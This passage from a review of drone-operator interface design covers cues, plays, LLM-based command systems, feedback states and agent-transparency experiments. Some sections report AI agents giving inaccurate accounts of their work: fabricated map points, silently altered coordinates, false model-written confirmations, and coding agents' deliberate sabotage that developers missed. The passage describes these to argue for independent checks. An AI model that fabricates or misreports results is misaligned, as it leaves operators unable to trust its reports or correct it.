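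Both used the convoy simulation, with its three wall screens and a tabletop for giving orders. Participants directed three simulated operators, each with three drones, and could hold the convoy or send it by a safer route. An eye tracker sat in front of the central map screen. For instance, if the enemy destroyed a drone and the participant did not look at the relevant part of the screen within three seconds, a warning message appeared below the map. A lost communication link made its status box blink red, and a red box flashed on the timeline when an airstrike was late. No cue appeared if the participant was already looking in the right place.

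Each trial had a score out of 100. Half the score came from the convoy's remaining health, 35% from finishing quickly, and 15% from reporting late strikes. Twice in each trial, the experimenters took participants away to do map puzzles, then brought them back just as the convoy needed a decision.

In the experiment on visual cues, 25 students with military training did one trial with cues and one without. Two of the trials with cues produced no usable data because the eye tracker failed to calibrate. Scores were higher with cues on average (p = .013), but trial order made a large difference. Participants who began without cues improved greatly when they got them, while those who began with cues scored about the same in both trials.

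The researchers suggest that people benefit most from the cues once they know the task. But the cues and practice may each have raised scores by a similar amount. The two gains would then have added up for one group and cancelled out for the other, and the cues would also help beginners. Testing the cues on separate groups, as the researchers recommend, would show which explanation is right.

The cues did not clearly help people recover from interruptions. After returning to a complex decision, participants typically took 7 seconds to act with cues and 11 without. For a simple decision, they took 5 seconds with cues and 4 without. Neither difference was statistically significant. In interviews, 88% said they had not noticed the cues, although some recalled that messages about destroyed drones had prompted them to send replacements. They may have taken the messages for an ordinary part of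 the display.

Someone looking at another screen can't see visual cues on the map, so the later experiment added a short beep and a spoken message. The software also began to give a cue when a participant had seen an event but failed to act on it. Thirty-five cadets and student veterans did one trial with visual cues alone and one with both visual cues and sound. There was no trial without cues, so the experiment can show only the effect of adding sound.

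The researchers analysed the scores with a regression, a statistical model that estimates how much each of several factors contributes to a result. In the model, sound added about 9 points to the score (8.84, p = .049), but this estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% range from just above zero to nearly 18 points. A gain of 9 points could mean that the convoy finished with 18 percentage points more health, or that the participant finished eight or nine places higher in the ranking used to score speed.

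The model also included measures of how participants scanned the map screen, which the researchers divided into 21 areas. They recorded the order in which each person looked at the areas, then measured how often the eyes returned to an area, how often these returns followed a repeated sequence, how long the sequences were, and how much their lengths varied. An operator who always checks the map, then the timeline, then the messages would produce long, regular sequences.

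Participants scored higher when their repeated sequences were shorter and more varied in length. The best scores went with moderate returning and moderate regularity, though regularity mattered only in a participant's first trial. The researchers conclude that a commander needs a scanning routine but must be ready to break it. This is plausible, but the causation could run the other way. A commander whose convoy is under attack may stare at a few areas because the mission is going badly.

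The result is so close to the usual cut-off of .05 that several weaknesses in the model could change whether it is significant. The model treats the 70 trials as independent, although each person did two. The researchers mention fitting a second model that allows for this, but do not report its results. They also used a stepwise procedure to choose the model's terms from about 30 candidates, which tends to make the chosen terms look more certain than they are. Finally, the 9-point difference is adjusted for how people scanned the screen, which sound may itself have changed, so it may differ from the raw difference between the two kinds of trial.

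The evidence for moderate scanning is weaker still. For returning and regularity, the model kept a squared term but not the linear one. This forces the fitted curve to be symmetrical around the average, so any best level will always fall exactly at the average.

The evidence on noticing does not depend on this model. In trials with sound, participants noticed 64% of major events before any cue appeared, compared with 46% in trials without sound (p = .003). The difference is odd because the sound played only after participants had missed something or failed to act. The researchers think the beeps kept people more alert in general, but they did not measure alertness.

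Using gaze as a trigger also has limits. The tracker covered only the map screen, so it could not detect whether someone had learned of an event from another display. Looking at a change also doesn't prove that the person has understood it. The students defending the warship looked at almost nine in ten critical changes and still failed to register some of them. The port's software would therefore need to repeat an alert if the operator looks but takes no action, as in the later experiment.

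Participants noticed more events with sound, but the software had to cue them just as often, so noticing more apparently didn't lead them to act sooner. The researchers propose adding possible actions to the alert. At the port, "Drone 5 low battery" would become "Drone 5 leaves the jetty in five minutes. Drone 2 can replace it in three", and the control for sending drone 2 would appear beside it.

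## Giving agents tasks and confirming what they did

When the port's operator presses the control to send drone 2 to the jetty, the order doesn't specify the route, height or camera angle, so the drone's software has to choose them. Every way of giving a task divides such choices between the operator and the agent, and this division largely determines which mistakes are likely.

| Method | What the operator specifies | What the agent fills in | Likely errors |
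|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoints | Each position on the map that each drone must pass through | How to fly between the positions | A misplaced or missing point, or two drones on crossing paths |
| Goal | A result, such as "keep the fuel jetty in view" | Which drones to use, and how | The agent meets the goal in a way the operator didn't want |
| Play | A named manoeuvre, its location and any limits | Which drones to use, their routes and their timing | The operator calls a play that only nearly fits |
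| Plain language | A sentence | What the sentence means, and then all the rest | The agent misreads a word or a place, or invents a missing detail |

### Waypoints and goals

Waypoints give the operator the most control but also the most work. In *Integrating Human-Robot Teaming Dynamics into Mission Planning Tools*, Aldridge, Errico and colleagues had 22 people at the US Military Academy move four simulated robots across a field in a wedge formation, stopping at three lines on the way. In one condition, participants placed a waypoint for each robot at each line, 12 in all. In the other, they placed one waypoint per line for the whole team, and software kept the robots in formation.

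With individual waypoints, the formations scored 9.45 out of 12 on average, while those produced by the software always scored 12. Participants answered 88% of questions about the situation correctly with individual waypoints and 93% with team waypoints. Both methods took about four minutes, and workload ratings were similar. The route was a straight line over flat ground, so the study probably understates the disadvantages of individual waypoints on a busy mission. The two conditions also used different planning software, which may explain part of the difference in correct answers.

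An operator who gives an agent a goal describes the result and leaves the method open. "Keep the fuel jetty in view" doesn't specify how clear the view must be, so a drone could meet the goal from so high up that a person on the jetty appears as a single dot. The operator can add a minimum level of detail, but has to think of the problem first.

People who give agents goals still want to be able to give more detailed orders. *Playbook for UAS*, a NASA presentation on goal-based planning for drones, recommends letting users control waypoints and make decisions on the ground. One comment was "Pilots don't like being told what to do." Users also wanted notifications at critical points.

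### How a play works

A play is a named, pre-designed team manoeuvre that the operator calls and adjusts, leaving the details to the agents. Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, took the idea from sports teams, whose players all know the playbook and so need only a play's name. They argue that the supervisor and subordinates must share a model of the work that divides large tasks into smaller ones, so that the supervisor can delegate at any level.

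At the port, an "identify boat" play might consist of choosing a drone, flying it to the boat, filming the boat and covering the sector the drone left. The operator can call the play and leave the details to the agents, or fix one part, for example by insisting on drone 4, and let the agents work out the rest.

*Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* reports, for example, that one operator could manage a dozen simulated vehicles with IMPACT, the US Air Force's base defence station.

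**Choosing the play.** A later version of IMPACT had 25 base defence plays. Each had a round icon with a symbol for its task, such as a plus sign for watching a point, a line for a road or a square for an area. The operator could choose an icon from a panel, or select a place or vehicle on the map to open a ring of suitable plays. For example, the ring for an uncrewed boat left out plays for ground vehicles. Seven of the eight operators in one experiment used these rings.

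**Setting constraints.** An operator can start a play by specifying only its type and location. In an example Frost and colleagues describe, the operator asks for air surveillance of a building, and an agent recommends a vehicle based on factors such as arrival time and fuel. A second program plans the best route around no-fly zones. The operator can add facts that the software lacks, such as fog that makes an ordinary camera useless.

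**Comparing plans.** The software may find several ways to carry out a play. *Visualization Methods for Communicating Unmanned Vehicle Plan Status* (Behymer, Ruff and colleagues, 2015) presents a prototype chart that compares three plans. The chart has a column for each measure, such as arrival time or time over the target, and the columns are wider for more important measures. Coloured marks in each column show how well each plan does on that measure. The operator might see that plan B arrives soonest but plan C can stay longest.

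A newer design for fighter cockpits also puts the alternatives on the map. *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) gives an example in which eight drones are about to attack an airfield when a missile launcher appears beside the runway. The display marks the growing risk to the current plan and puts two alternatives next to it. The pilot can show both on the map in different colours and compare their timelines. Fighter pilots helped to develop the design but have not yet evaluated it.

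Comparing plans is most useful when they differ in something the software can't decide, such as how many drones the mission is worth. It is a weak check on the planner itself, because all the plans may share a mistake. If the port's planner has drone 3 wrongly recorded as having a night camera, plans A, B and C may all rely on that camera.

**Adjusting.** The operator can edit a play before starting it or while it is running, for instance by changing a drone's flight path from a circle to a figure of eight. IMPACT draws routes as dashed lines while the operator is preparing a play and as solid lines once the play has started. *Enabling human-autonomy teaming with multi-unmanned vehicle control interfaces* (Calhoun, Bartik and colleagues, 2021) describes a range of control from fully manual to fully autonomous, and recommends more research on two-way communication and on redirecting the agents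 during complex missions.

**Monitoring.** IMPACT compares each play with its plan and warns the operator if, for example, a vehicle will arrive late. Behymer and colleagues tested a pie chart and a bar chart for showing such deviations. Both used green for normal, yellow for a slight deviation and red for a severe one, and showed whether the value was too high or too low. Twelve people each answered 192 questions, half with each chart. They answered 97% of the questions correctly and were faster with the bar chart. They were slower with seven measures than with three, which is a reason to show only a few by default. The charts didn't change while people looked at them, and the participants had no other work, so the experiment didn't test whether a busy operator would notice a bar turning red.

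Evidence on plays as a whole is favourable but limited. *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance* (2005) reports three experiments in which people directed up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag, using plays, waypoints or both. The flexible interface improved performance. In a later experiment, eight people with military experience did better on several measures with IMPACT than with a station that had no plays, and needed fewer mouse clicks. IMPACT also had other aids, including a task manager, so the improvement can't be attributed to the plays alone.

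A play also works only in situations its designers foresaw. Suppose two unknown boats approach the port from opposite directions and the only suitable play is "identify boat". Calling it twice could assign drone 6 to cover two empty sectors at once. An operator who is used to plays may pick the closest play anyway and be out of practice at building a response by hand. Training should therefore include situations that no play fits.

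### Working agreements

Calling a play assigns one job. A working agreement settles in advance who handles each kind of task and under what conditions, so nobody has to decide when the task arrives. IMPACT's researchers proposed such agreements for its task manager. The port's might look like this:

| Task | Who handles it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Send a drone to charge and cover its sector | Planning agent | Ask the operator if a sector would be unwatched for more than two minutes |
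| Bring home a drone with a failing motor | The drone | Tell the operator immediately |
| Send a drone to identify an unknown boat | Operator | The planning agent prepares the play |
| Call out the patrol boat | Operator | The agents may not do this |
| Anything not listed | Operator | The planning agent marks it as unassigned |

The last row is needed because nobody can list every task in advance. Without it, the operator and the planning agent could each leave an unusual task to the other, or both act on it. For example, the operator might send drone 2 to the jetty while the agent sends drone 6.

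An agreement that suits a quiet night may be wrong during an emergency, so the port may need more than one. The console should then show which one is in force, because an operator who thinks the planning agent is still covering empty sectors won't check them.

### Plain-language orders

Operators who give tasks in plain language don't have to learn icons and menus, and they can describe a task that has no play. The agent has to work out what the operator means before it can plan. Recent systems do this with large language models, the type of software behind chatbots.

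*An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns spoken orders and marks on an image into a plan for three drones. One drone maps obstacles, another searches for survivors with a heat camera, and the third relays radio signals. The language model divides the work among the drones and writes the code that will control them. The operator reads a summary of the plan, opens the reasoning or code if necessary, and either approves the plan or explains what is wrong with it.

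Ten drone operators, from novices to experts, each tried four methods at 10 simulated disaster sites:

| Method | Successful missions | Average time | Workload (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator writes the code | 87% | 1,295 seconds | 71.2 |
| Language model without added search-and-rescue knowledge or worked examples | 11% | 393 seconds | 68.5 |
| The new system, without operator review | 62% | 387 seconds | 42.8 |
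| The new system, with operator review | 94% | 463 seconds | 28.3 |

Compared with writing code, the full system cut mission time by 64% and workload by 42.9 points, or about 60%. (The abstract mislabels the 42.9-point drop as 42.9%.) But few operators direct drones by writing and debugging a program, and the experiment does not show whether plain language is faster than calling a play or clicking on a map.

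Operator review added 76 seconds and raised the success rate from 62% to 94%. But half of the failures without review were collisions with wind zones that appeared after the mission started. An operator who had received a weather alert could tell the system to avoid the area, so some of the improvement probably came from newer information rather than from finding mistakes in the plan. The effect of review on workload is unclear because the paper's text swaps the two workload figures given in its results table.

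The system in *UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, October 2026) needs even less from the operator. One example order is "I need to check the houses; one of them might be on fire." A language model that can read images marks the houses on an older aerial picture. Ordinary software divides the marked points among up to five drones, and a small model checks each drone's pictures for signs of fire.

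The drones found the fire, crash or oil spill in 244 of 255 simulated missions, or 96%. A mission counted as successful if at least one reported picture showed the incident. The drones reported a median of 37 pictures per mission. In wildfire missions, typically only 57% of the pictures showed the fire, so somebody would have to sort through the rest.

No people took part in the tests, so there is no evidence yet on how well an operator would do this sorting or how tiring it would be. The orders were also fixed sentences that never named a location, so the 96% doesn't measure how often the system would misunderstand a location like "the red-roofed house behind the school".

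Agents can also be too slow for urgent orders. Depending on the model, they needed a median of 135 to 180 seconds to plan a mission, run the simulation and check the images. The port's operator has 30 seconds to send drone 4. Even if planning took only a quarter of the agents' total time, it would take about 34 to 45 seconds, so a single click would be safer for that order.

Speech doesn't necessarily make orders faster. In the IMPACT experiment, eight operators could call plays by mouse, touch or voice, and they used voice for only three of 388 plays. The speech software got 23% of words wrong even when operators used the approved phrases. Modern software recognises words much better, but the operators also found the mouse quick and dependable. They did use speech for most of their questions, such as which vehicle could reach a place fastest. The port could offer speech for such questions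 before relying on it for orders.

A language model can also confuse the plan with the commands that carry it out. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) write in *Chat with UAV* that a single model that both plans and writes the commands may put code into the plan or planning into the code. They used one agent for planning and another for execution, and report a 30% higher success rate than with a single agent. Separating the two jobs could also give the operator a readable plan to inspect before the software turns it into commands.

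### Catching a misread order

Suppose the operator types "Send drone 4 to the boat by the jetty", meaning track 27, but the software picks a tug moored at the jetty. If the software replies "Sending drone 4 to the boat by the jetty", it only repeats the operator's words, so the operator has no reason to object.

Pilots read a controller's instructions back to catch misheard numbers. A language model may get every word right and still misunderstand the order, so its readback has to show how it interpreted the order. If the model chose the wrong boat, a tug, as drone 4's destination, the port's map could highlight the tug, draw the drone's route to it, and add "arrives in one minute, harbour entrance unwatched for three". The operator would see the mistake at a glance.

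*Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* (Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype in which the operator previews and confirms each drone movement before it happens. One agent matches phrases such as "eastern tree line" to features on a map, and another selects drones and prepares their commands. The operator can also give follow-up orders such as "Now, move it to the nearest safe landing zone". The software must infer from the earlier conversation which drone "it" refers to, and the preview would reveal a wrong guess.

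A preview helps only if it shows the order that the drones will receive. In an early version of UAV-SwarmAgent, the language model wrote the code that sent out the drones, and one model silently rescaled the coordinates, which shifted every route. A preview map drawn before the rescaling would have looked correct. Sautenkov and colleagues solved the problem by moving route calculation into fixed software that the model can call but not rewrite. The port's designers should also draw the preview from the final commands.

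People notice a misplaced line more easily than a missing one. In five of UAV-SwarmAgent's 11 failed missions, the model put no waypoint near the incident, so no drone flew over it. A preview that shades the ground the cameras will cover would make an unvisited house stand out more than a preview that only marks waypoints with dots.

### From "sent" to "verified"

After the operator confirms the order, the feedback panel has to show how far the order has progressed, because a single tick beside "Drone 4 to track 27" could mean any of six things.

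| State | Evidence for it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | The console has transmitted the order | Drone 4 may be out of radio range |
| Received | Drone 4 has replied with the order's number | It may be unable to carry out the order |
| Accepted | Drone 4's software has checked the order and returned an arrival time | Something may stop it from starting |
| Under way | Drone 4's measured position is moving along the route | It may be flying to the wrong boat |
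| Done | Drone 4 reports that it is filming the boat | The camera may be pointing at the tug |
| Verified | The picture shows a boat at the position where the radar has track 27 | The boat's purpose may still be unclear |

The panel also needs to show orders that the operator has prepared but not sent. In the IMPACT experiment, two operators called plays by voice and then forgot to confirm them. The plays stayed in an open window while the operators did other work, and these calls took an average of 14 minutes. An operator who forgets to confirm a play may believe that a drone is on its way.

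The stuck relief valve at Three Mile Island shows what can happen when a panel displays a command but not its result. A control room light was on while the valve's solenoid, the electromagnet that opened it, had power. When the control system cut the power to close the valve, the light went out, as designed. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but coolant kept escaping through it for more than two hours.

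When the operator orders Drone 4 to film track 27, the port's panel should show "order sent" until the drone replies. Showing "Drone 4: filming track 27" as soon as the operator presses the button would report an action the drone has not confirmed. If no reply comes within two seconds, the panel should show "no reply" instead of "failed", because the drone may have received the order and its reply may have been lost. The console can then resend the order with the same number, so the drone can recognise the repeat. Otherwise, a drone that receives "move 200 metres north" twice may move 400 metres.

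When a drone refuses an order, the interface should show the reason. In a study of crews working with an autonomous pilot, participants disliked a mode in which the software could reject their input without explanation. If the port's operator sees "Refused: not enough battery to return", they know to choose another drone.

Software can do much of the checking. *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (Kaufmann, Trybula and colleagues, 2022) describes Copilot, an assistant that helped one supervisor deploy a team of robots in an underground competition. Copilot checks each task before it starts and after it ends, and records it as pending, active, successful or failed. If the final check fails, Copilot retries the task several times and allows more time before asking the supervisor for help. A person must still handle some steps, such as deciding whether to send a robot into a cave.

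Preparing and launching four robots involved about 60 tasks. In an earlier version of Copilot, the supervisor had to start most tasks by hand and confirm that each had succeeded. The supervisor had less to remember but more to do, so the developers automated more of the checks.

Automatic checks are only as good as the evidence they use. To confirm that a motor is running, a check should measure its speed, because checking only that the power is on repeats the mistake of the valve light. Repeated attempts can also hide a fault. If drone 4's camera starts on the fifth try, the panel should show that it took five tries, because the camera may not start at all next time.

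### Mode errors

A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode of a system but is wrong in the current mode. In 1992, an Airbus A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. French investigators thought the crew had probably meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. The autopilot was in a mode that treated the same digits as 3,300 feet per minute, which is roughly four times as steep.

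At the port, clicking on a boat might open its details in one mode and send the selected drone to it in another. An operator who clicks on track 27 to read about it could pull drone 5 away from the jetty by mistake. The feedback panel would correctly show that drone 5 had accepted the order, but the operator might not look because they would not know they had given one.

Agents make mode errors more likely because they can change modes on their own. Drone 4 might switch from following a boat to returning home when its battery runs low. If the operator then orders it to "continue", the drone could keep flying home. With eight drones, the operator would have to remember eight modes as well as the working agreement in force.

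The surest way to prevent mode errors is to remove the mode. The port could use a click only to show details and a separate button to send a drone. Where modes are necessary, the display should show them where the operator is already looking, such as on the drone's icon or beside the command box. When a drone changes mode by itself, the panel should report the new mode and the reason. Previewing a command also helps, because the operator could notice an unexpected line from drone 5 to track 27 before the drone moved.

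### How far to trust an agent's own report

"Done" in the feedback panel usually means only that the agent has reported finishing the task, and the agent can be mistaken. If drone 4's navigation is off by 300 metres, the drone will fly to the wrong place and report that it has arrived, because it uses the same faulty position to steer and to report.

A report that nothing was found is especially hard to check. In six of UAV-SwarmAgent's 11 failed missions, a drone flew over the incident but the model checking its pictures didn't report it, so the operator would have received nothing to question. "Searched, nothing detected" is therefore more accurate than "area clear", and the panel should let the operator open a sample of the pictures.

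An agent can also return fabricated results that look like finished work. UAV-SwarmAgent checks for this when it asks a model to find buildings on a map. If several of the returned points lie in a straight line at equal intervals, the software discards the answer as fabricated, because real buildings are rarely arranged that way. The test would miss invented points scattered at random, and Sautenkov and colleagues don't report how often the evenly spaced pattern occurred.

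Having the operator read the agent's work may not be enough either. In the experiment on coding agents described earlier, 94% of developers failed to notice deliberate sabotage. A well-written summary can make operators less likely to check the work, because it gives the impression that someone already has.

In the prototype by Merritt and colleagues, a language model writes a summary after every command. The operator sees the summary as confirmation, and the system stores it as context for later orders. If the summary wrongly says that drone 5 is at the main building, the operator receives a false confirmation and the next order may rely on the wrong position. A safer design would take each drone's position and task state directly from its measurements, and let the model describe them but not change them.

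Independent confirmation is evidence that the agent doesn't control and that would look different if the task had failed. For drone 4, this could be the harbour radar, a picture from another drone, or a call from the patrol boat's crew. For the planning agent's claim that all sectors are covered, a separate program could calculate the coverage from the drones' positions and camera angles. Asking another copy of the same language model gives weaker confirmation, because both copies may make the same mistake.

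Spot checks by the operator find fewer problems than people might expect. Suppose the agents report 40 completed tasks a night and two of the reports are false. If the operator checks one report in ten at random, the chance of missing both is:

0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

Both false reports would go undetected on about four nights in five. Automatic checks should therefore cover every task, leaving the operator to verify the reports that would do the most harm if false, such as a claim that somebody is watching the fuel jetty.

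### Correcting the agent

When an operator corrects an agent, the change can apply to one plan, the rest of the mission or every mission from then on. The disaster-response system of Ji and colleagues applies corrections to the current plan. If the operator rejects it and says "Avoid the northwest quadrant", the system treats the correction as a high-priority constraint and produces a new plan. It replanned successfully in 97% of the cases that operators flagged. The language model doesn't change. To make a correction permanent, somebody would have to add it to the collection of rules and facts that the model consults.

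Other systems are meant to learn from corrections directly. *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control* (Madison, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024) sets out a research agenda for the US Army. People could guide an agent by giving instructions, demonstrating a task, changing an action the agent was about to take, or rating its results. The agent could keep what experienced staff had taught it after they moved to other posts.

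Madison and colleagues' list of unsolved problems includes combining the different kinds of feedback and working out from them what a person wants in a long, complicated plan. Most existing methods also learn from one person, or treat feedback from several people as if it came from one. At the port, the night operator may want drone 6 near the ferry terminal while the day operator prefers the harbour entrance. An agent that averaged their corrections could put the drone somewhere that suits neither.

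Even a correction from one person can have several meanings. Suppose the planning agent moves drone 6 from the ferry terminal to the harbour entrance and the operator sends it back. The agent could conclude that it must always cover the terminal, that it must do so when a ferry is due, or that it should have sent drone 2 to the harbour entrance instead.

The console could ask the operator how long the change should last, with choices such as "this time", "tonight" and "until someone changes it". For a lasting change, it should show the new rule in words, such as "Keep one drone at the ferry terminal for 15 minutes before each arrival", along with who made it and a way to undo it. Before the rule takes effect, software could apply it to last month's records and show which drone movements would have been different.

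This check matters because the operator may have overruled a good decision. Wrongly sending drone 6 back once leaves the port with a poorly placed drone for a few minutes, but if the agent learns from the correction, it may repeat the mistake every night.

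## Showing what an agent plans, why, and how sure it is

An operator who can't see why the planning agent moved drone 6 has nothing on the screen to check the decision against, and may overrule a good decision or accept a bad one. Agent transparency is how far the display lets the operator see an agent's plan, its reasons and the outcome it expects. More transparency usually means more to read, so designers have to work out which information is worth the operator's time.

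### Three levels of transparency

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) proposed the model that most experiments now use. It adapts Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, which describe what the operator knows, to describe what the display shows about the agent. Level 1 is the agent's current state, goal and proposed actions. Level 2 is its reasons, including limits such as fuel or impassable terrain. Level 3 is the outcome it expects, the chance of success and any uncertainty in the prediction.

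Suppose the port's planning agent recommends sending drone 4 to look at track 27.

| Level | What the display could show |
|---|---|
| 1: the plan | Send drone 4 to film track 27. Drone 6 moves to the harbour entrance. |
| 2: the reasons | No camera has viewed track 27. Drone 3 is nearer but has no night camera. Drone 4 has one and enough battery to return. |
| 3: the expected outcome | Picture expected in 1:50 to 2:40, needed by 2:30. Ferry terminal unwatched for ten minutes. Uncertain: headwind. Assumes the boat keeps its course and speed. |

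The picture has to arrive within two and a half minutes to help the operator decide whether to call out the patrol boat. A single estimate of "two minutes" suggests that it will, but the range shows that it might arrive too late, which could persuade the operator to call the boat out straight away.

The three messages contain 63 words, which take about 16 seconds to read at four words a second. Drone 4 doesn't leave until the operator has decided, so the picture would arrive between 2:06 and 2:56 after the recommendation appeared. Reading the full explanation therefore makes it more likely that the picture comes too late. Reading only levels 1 and 3 would take about 10 seconds.

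Chen and colleagues treat the levels as different kinds of information, not as steps, so an operator in a hurry might need only the plan and its expected outcome. Bhaskara (2017) pointed out in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* that nobody had tested this suggestion.

Making a display more transparent should lower trust if it reveals that an agent is unreliable. Chen and colleagues judge a display by whether operators accept the agent's good recommendations and reject its bad ones. They also list a mistake in which the operator rightly rejects a bad recommendation but replaces it with another bad plan. At the port, for example, the operator might send drone 3, which can't see in the dark. The experiments on recommended plans and routes described below can't detect this mistake, because participants had only two options and one was right.

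### Plan A or plan B

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, tested the model with people who directed a mixed team of simulated vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended plan A, with plan B as its second choice. Every participant completed 24 missions, eight at each of three levels of transparency.

In three of every eight missions, plan B was better than plan A because of information from outside the agent, such as the commander's intentions or an intelligence report. Participants received four messages before each mission, two of them relevant, and had to work out whether these made plan A the worse choice.

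At the lowest level, the display showed only the plans. The next level added reasons, in text and in a wheel-shaped chart whose wedges stood for factors such as speed and coverage. The highest level also marked uncertainty by making a wedge or a vehicle icon see-through and adding a line such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed". This table is based on the rates Bhaskara gives for the two higher levels and the gain from the lowest. The last row combines the two rates, weighted five missions to three.

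| | Plans only | With reasons | With reasons and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted plan A when it was right | about 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Rejected plan A when it was wrong | about 55% | 67% | 81% |
| Chose correctly overall | about 68% | about 80% | about 86% |

Seeing the agent's reasons helped people both to accept good plans and to reject bad ones. Seeing its uncertainty hardly changed how often they accepted good plans, but helped them considerably to reject bad ones. Participants trusted the agent's decisions more when it showed its plan, reasons and uncertainty than when it showed only its plan, even though they rejected more of its mistakes. Mercado and colleagues found no increase in workload or response time.

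The highest level may have added both predicted outcomes and uncertainty, as *Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017) describes it. If so, the experiment can't show which of them helped. Stowers and others separated the two in a follow-up. One version of the display gave reasons, another added predictions, and a third added uncertainty to both. Adding uncertainty improved decisions overall, most clearly when the agent's first choice was wrong. It did not significantly raise trust, and people rated that version the least usable. According to Bhaskara, the published account left out the statistics needed to tell whether some of these differences were significant.

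Each uncertainty message in the follow-up paired something the agent did not know, such as how long a search would take, with the assumption it had made instead, such as that the search would be quick. The assumption is probably the more useful part, because an operator may know it is false. The port's message about track 27 uses the same pattern.

*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) compared basic information alone, basic information with reasons, and both of these with uncertainty. With the fuller displays, participants performed better and judged better when to trust the agent, and they did not report significantly more workload. However, they took longer to respond, probably because they had more to read. Designers therefore can't count on Mercado and colleagues' finding that transparency doesn't slow responses.

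In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, the agent's first choice was wrong in more than a third of the missions. Nobody would put such an agent into service, and frequent errors give people a strong reason to read explanations. The experiment provides little evidence about operators whose agent is wrong once in 50 recommendations, who may stop reading the explanations long before the error comes.

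### When one more fact made things worse

Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, tested whether people are less complacent when an agent gives its reasons. They measured complacency by how often people accepted a wrong recommendation. Sixty people, mostly young adults recruited through a university, each supervised a convoy of three vehicles while also watching for threats and answering questions from command. Over three missions, an agent called RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes, six of them wrong. Participants could identify the wrong ones using command's messages, for example a report that a hazard on the original route had cleared.

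Each participant saw one of three versions of the agent's message. The first only recommended a change of route. The second added the reason, such as dense fog. The third also gave the age, in hours, of the report behind the recommendation.

| Average per person | No reason | Reason | Reason and age of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted (out of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Correct decisions (out of 18) | 14.1 | 15.7 | 14.7 |
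| Trust in the agent (12 to 84) | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |
| Usability (8 to 56) | 46.8 | 40.8 | 45.8 |

People who saw no reason accepted more than half of the wrong suggestions. Showing the reason cut this by almost two-thirds, probably because people could check it. Someone who read "dense fog" could compare it with command's messages and find that the fog had cleared. All three groups rejected only about one of the 12 correct suggestions, so seeing the reason did not make people suspicious of everything.

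Adding the age of the report removed about 70% of the improvement, even though age should help people judge whether a report is out of date. Wright and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, because a person who learns that a report of fog is four hours old still has to guess whether fog lasts that long. The port's display also depends on the age of its data, so it should state what the age means for the decision, as in "Position too old to rely on".

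The ratings would have misled a design team. The people who saw only the reason accepted the fewest wrong suggestions but gave the lowest scores for trust and usability. Those who also saw the report's age trusted the agent significantly more and accepted more than twice as many wrong suggestions. Workload did not differ significantly between the groups, so measuring it would not have revealed the problem either.

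In a second experiment, the map also showed hazards on the alternative route. Reasons then had little effect on how many wrong suggestions people accepted, and differences between individuals mattered more. The age of the report again seemed to encourage complacency, as people decided faster and performed worse. Reasons seem to matter most when the operator has no other way to judge a plan, and less when the map already shows what is wrong with it.

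### What the reviews agree on

Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, searched more than 1,500 papers and found 17 suitable experiments, about half of them military. Overall, transparency showed promise for improving situation awareness and performance without adding workload, both when people responded to an agent's proposals and when they supervised agents. The results varied with the task, the kind of agent, and how well designers had built the extra information into the main display.

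A later experiment with 34 ship navigators fits this trend, as awareness improved and workload did not increase. Neither measure shows how long a navigator needs to understand the display. A team that borrows the approach should time that as well, because even an accurate understanding may come too late when the ship is closing on another.

Bhaskara's earlier, more cautious review of five studies found that showing an agent's reasons generally improved performance, but that adding further information did not reliably improve it more. In one study, people monitored a small robot accompanying a squad of soldiers. Those who also saw its predicted outcomes understood and anticipated events better than those who saw only its reasons, but also showing its uncertainty brought no further gain. In another, people chose routes for a squad with a robot. Those who also saw how each route would affect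 supplies used more of the robot's fuel than those who saw only the reasons.

The reviews therefore support showing reasons more strongly than showing any further information. A plausible explanation for the mixed results is that an extra item helps only when the operator can tell how it should change the choice. For example, "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed" is a reason to prefer the plan that doesn't depend on speed, but "Time of report: four hours ago" doesn't favour either route unless the operator has a rule for interpreting it.

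### When an explanation makes bad advice more convincing

Showing an agent's reasons can also make people rely on it too much. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) gave people AI advice on law-school admission test questions and on whether reviews were positive or negative. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve how well the person and AI performed together.

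This seems to contradict the first RoboLeader experiment, in which reasons helped people reject bad suggestions, but the tasks differed in what people could check. RoboLeader gave a hazard as its reason, and command sent a separate message saying whether the hazard was still there. People answering a hard logic question get no such message, so they can judge the explanation only by whether it sounds right.

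Designers can use this difference to test each reason they plan to display. "Drone 3 has no night camera" passes because the operator can check it against the equipment list. "Drone 4 offers the best balance of speed and coverage" fails because no separate evidence could show it to be false, so displaying it would make the recommendation more convincing without making it easier to correct.

### How sure the agent is

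A label such as "Confidence: 90%" beside the plan for drone 4 could mean a 90% chance that the drone will arrive in time, that its picture will identify the boat, or that no other plan is better. The operator would act differently in each case, so the label has to specify which event it refers to.

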